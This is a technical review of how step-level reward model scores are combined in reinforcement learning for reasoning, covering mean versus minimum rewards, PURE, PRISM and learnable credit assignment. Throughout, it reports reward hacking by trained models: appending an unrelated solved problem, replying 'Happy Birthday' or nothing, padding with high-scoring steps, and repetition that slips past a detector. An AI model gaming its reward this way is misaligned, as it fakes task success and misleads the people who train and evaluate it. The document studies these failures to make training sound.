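Using one verdict on the whole solution avoids these problems but creates another. In some runs, the model attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem it could already solve. The judge graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it stopped this. With that requirement, a model trained on the judge's overall verdict averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known correct answers.

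### Training on the mean or the minimum

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of two rules in training. It trained models on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. A medical PRM scored every step, and the reward was either the minimum or the mean of the scores, with all other settings the same.

Training on the minimum score raised accuracy on one set of questions to 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model's, and the reward levelled off at about 0.75. Training on the mean score left accuracy 0.9 points below the untrained model's, even though the reward climbed almost to its maximum of 1.

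Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to padding with high-scoring steps. In their comparison, they tracked reward and accuracy but not the number of steps, so their results support this explanation but don't prove it. When using the minimum, they also had to give zero reward to any solution without a readable final answer, because the PRM didn't check whether a solution ended with one.

### PURE replaces the sum with the minimum

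Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its return, the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, with distant ones often discounted. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing rewards this way is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum of those rewards instead.

If step w has the lowest reward, every step up to and including w gets that lowest reward as its return, and every later step gets zero. The earlier steps share the blame because they led the model to the bad one. PURE implements this by transforming each reward rᵢ before the usual training code adds them up:

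r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

The lowest reward gets the most weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, that reward gets all the weight, and the sum of the transformed rewards approaches the minimum of the original rewards. As T grows, the weights even out and the sum approaches their mean. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1.

In the next example, the judge gives positive rewards to good steps and a negative reward to a wrong step. The rewards are summed without discounting.

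| Step | Judge's reward | Return under the sum | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, even the wrong step has a positive return, because a good step follows it. The first step gets the most credit, largely because it has the most steps after it. In one real solution, three planning steps came before six steps of working, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely. A model trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

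The product is another alternative to the sum, but Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected it in a blog post on PURE because it drifts towards zero and can't handle negative rewards.

The team trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM trained on human step labels. With the sum, training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint.

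| Model | Untrained | PRM only (minimum) | Verified answers only | PRM plus 10% verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training on the PRM alone worked about as well as training on verified answers, and PRM-based training needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result for every model.

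However, the headline figure of 53.3% depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed method scored 82.5% and the PRM alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed method leads by only 0.6 points for that model and by about 2.5 points for each of the other two models. Mixing therefore probably helps, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

### Reward hacking that the minimum doesn't prevent

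Every PURE run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed. In the run shown in most detail, the PRM's reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

The PRM gave these replies high scores because it scores only the text so far, which doesn't show that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum didn't help, as with omissions in agent runs, because a reply with no wrong step has no low score. Verified answers help because an empty reply is never correct.

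In a different version of the method, the model wrote one enormous step. This version subtracted an average at every step to judge whether a reward was better than usual, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing how they calculated the average. Training can therefore produce solutions with few steps even when the combining rule doesn't favour them, if another part of the training does.

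Verified answers didn't fully protect training either. When the team doubled the weight on the PRM's rewards, training collapsed at step 365, only a few updates after the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. Withholding reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the model began producing kinds of repetition that the program missed.

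Reward hacking can also occur without any combining rule. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents by having a PRM rank alternative responses at each step. The PRM's reward kept rising, but the success rate peaked and then fell as the agent's behaviour moved away from the PRM's training data. Scores from several PRMs trained on separate parts of the data also rose, so comparing them didn't reveal the problem.

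### Judges that over-credit wrong steps

Training is especially sensitive to wrong steps with high scores, because the model learns to produce more of them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. A standard form of reinforcement learning penalises the model, with strength β, for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy then multiplies each step's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, raising a wrong step's score from 0.1 to 0.9 makes that step about 3,000 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

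Such errors are common. On PRMBench, a test of step judgments, a leading PRM from Qwen accepted 69% of wrong steps and rejected only 4% of correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues trace this partly to the training data. In the human-labelled set that many PRMs use, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of whole solutions are, so PRMs are trained on far more correct steps than wrong ones.

The PRISM training method shows the PRM a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution and trains it to score the correct one higher. To get more difficult examples without new human labels, PRISM also takes a later step from the same solution and presents it too early. That step may be true and relevant, but it doesn't yet follow from the steps before it.

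With PRISM, the share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. This trade-off may suit training but not pass-or-fail verdicts. If errors were independent, the any-failure rule would wrongly fail 74% of sound ten-step solutions, up from 35%.

A theorem about best-of-N selection with a yes-or-no judge supports accepting this trade. Let p be the share of candidate solutions that are right and b the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts. If the judge never rejects a right solution, the chance of choosing a right one approaches p / (p + (1 − p)b) as N grows. With p = 20% and b = 50%, that limit is one third, however many candidates the model writes. If the judge instead never accepts a wrong solution, rejecting some right ones only means the model needs more attempts.

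The theorem covers each kind of error separately, which makes wrongful rejections look less harmful than they are. When a judge makes both kinds of error, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the limit, because incorrect ones then make up a larger share of the solutions it accepts.

In reinforcement learning with a small model, replacing the original PRM with the PRISM version raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 31.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy also rose on two other benchmarks, but it fell slightly on two more and stayed at zero on a sixth. The results show a large gain on easy problems but not a general improvement in reasoning.

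### Learning step scores from trajectory labels

A developer may know only whether each solution was right, not which steps were wrong. They can still train a step judge by combining its step scores into one prediction for the whole solution, comparing that prediction with the solution's right-or-wrong label, and adjusting the judge to reduce the error. The combining rule determines which step scores training pushes up or down.

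Statisticians call this problem multiple instance learning. The training data consists of groups, and a group is positive if at least one of its members is. For example, a medical slide is labeled abnormal if any small region is abnormal, but the label doesn't identify the region. The any-failure rule is the case where the members are steps and "positive" means "contains an error".

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* applies this idea to reasoning in a method called learnable credit assignment (LCA). Each member of a group is the solution up to a given step, so once an error occurs, every later member contains it. The judge estimates the probability p that each member contains an error.

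Training on the maximum of these probabilities, the obvious combining rule, failed because the PRM turned into an ORM. It learned to predict almost no chance of error until the last step, where its estimate jumped. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM can predict the label from that prefix alone, and the maximum does not reward it for detecting the error earlier.

LCA instead uses a softmax-weighted sum:

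score = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where wᵢ = exp(pᵢ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(pₙ/α)]

The formula approaches the maximum as the temperature α approaches zero, and the mean as α grows. It is the same as PURE's formula, but with error probabilities in place of quality scores.

The next table shows why the temperature matters. A five-step solution has its first error at step 3. One judge gives the steps error probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The other gives 0 for the first four steps and 0.95 for the last. Because the solution is wrong, training favours the judge with the higher combined score.

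| Combining rule | Judge that finds the error at step 3 | Judge that waits until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Weighted sum, α = 1 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.19 |

A higher temperature rewards the judge more for finding the error early, but also for flagging correct steps in wrong solutions. If it gave all five members 0.95, its combined score would be 0.95 under every rule. Training discourages this because similar correct steps also appear in right solutions, where flagging them makes the prediction worse.

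The theorem behind LCA assumes that solutions have a maximum length. It also assumes there is a fixed M such that, for any set of error-free members, the chance of finding one of them in a wrong solution is at most M times the chance of finding one in a right solution. Under these assumptions, if α is small enough, only the judge that labels every member correctly minimizes the expected loss, apart from cases with zero probability.

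This doesn't guarantee that training will find that judge. The theorem also assumes that a solution is labelled wrong exactly when it contains an error, but a solution with an error can still reach the right answer by luck. The main experiments used α = 1, which gives a member that certainly contains an error only 2.7 times the weight of one that certainly doesn't. This weighting is closer to the mean than to the maximum, so α = 1 may not be small enough for the theorem to apply.

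The experimental results are better evidence for the method. When final answers were the only labels, LCA had the highest average F1 of six methods for finding the first error. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 40.2 and the runner-up scored 38.1. With a smaller model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. LCA's lead with the larger model came from the easier problems, and other methods did better on both sets of competition problems.

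A separate test compared ways of combining the steps. It used solutions with human step labels but kept only whether each solution contained an error. The weighted sum with α = 0.2 beat four common alternatives, including the plain mean of the predictions and methods that learn how much weight to give each step. Its F1 of 64.3 was close to that of a judge trained on all the step labels. This score isn't comparable with the 40.2 above because the test used a different base model and cleaner labels than those based on final answers.

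Replacing 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones still labelled as sound, to imitate lucky answers, lowered F1 only to 62.0. But lucky answers were far more common than that on the hardest problems in ProcessBench, so the labels there could be much noisier.

The best temperature varied from 0.03 to 1 across the experiments, so a developer would have to tune it. Tuning requires some solutions with known errors, even if the training doesn't.

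### A reward for training a step judge

When step labels are available, a developer can train the judge with reinforcement learning, but must combine its many correct and incorrect judgments into one reward. Rahman and colleagues had to do this for Scout, their small judge of agent runs (not the transcript-scanning package of the same name).

Rewarding Scout only when it labelled every step correctly would have given it almost nothing to learn from. A judge that is right on 95% of steps, with independent errors, labels every step of a 100-step run correctly only 0.6% of the time. The team sampled four analyses of each run, so about 98% of the time all four would score zero and the algorithm would have no higher-scoring analysis to reinforce.

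Another option was to average two recalls, the share of correct steps that the judge accepts and the share of wrong steps that it flags. But a judge that calls every step correct would still score 0.5, and this habit is easy to learn because most steps are correct. Multiplying the recalls instead gives such a judge a score of zero.

| Judge's behaviour on a run with errors | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Average | Product |
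|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calls every step wrong | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags half of the steps at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Catches a few errors | 95% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Catches most errors | 90% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.63 |

This product always has two factors, so it doesn't drift as the number of steps grows. But it doesn't prevent guessing, since a judge that flags steps at random earns about as much as a careful one that catches a quarter of the errors. Error-free runs discourage guessing, because the judge earns the step reward on them only if it calls every step correct.

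The product is also zero until the judge catches at least one real error, so all four analyses could again score zero. The full reward is therefore 0.7 times the step reward, plus 0.3 if the judge is right about whether the run contains an error. The added 0.3 helps early in training, though a judge can also get it by flagging the wrong step in a faulty run.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes what can happen without such a balance when a judge is trained to write criticisms that match those written by people. When the reward was recall alone, the judge wrote far too many criticisms. Switching to F1, which also penalises criticisms that don't match, worked for a while, but with longer training the judge learned to repeat the same criticism. Scout can't add repeated judgments in this way, because the agent's run fixes the number of steps it has to label.
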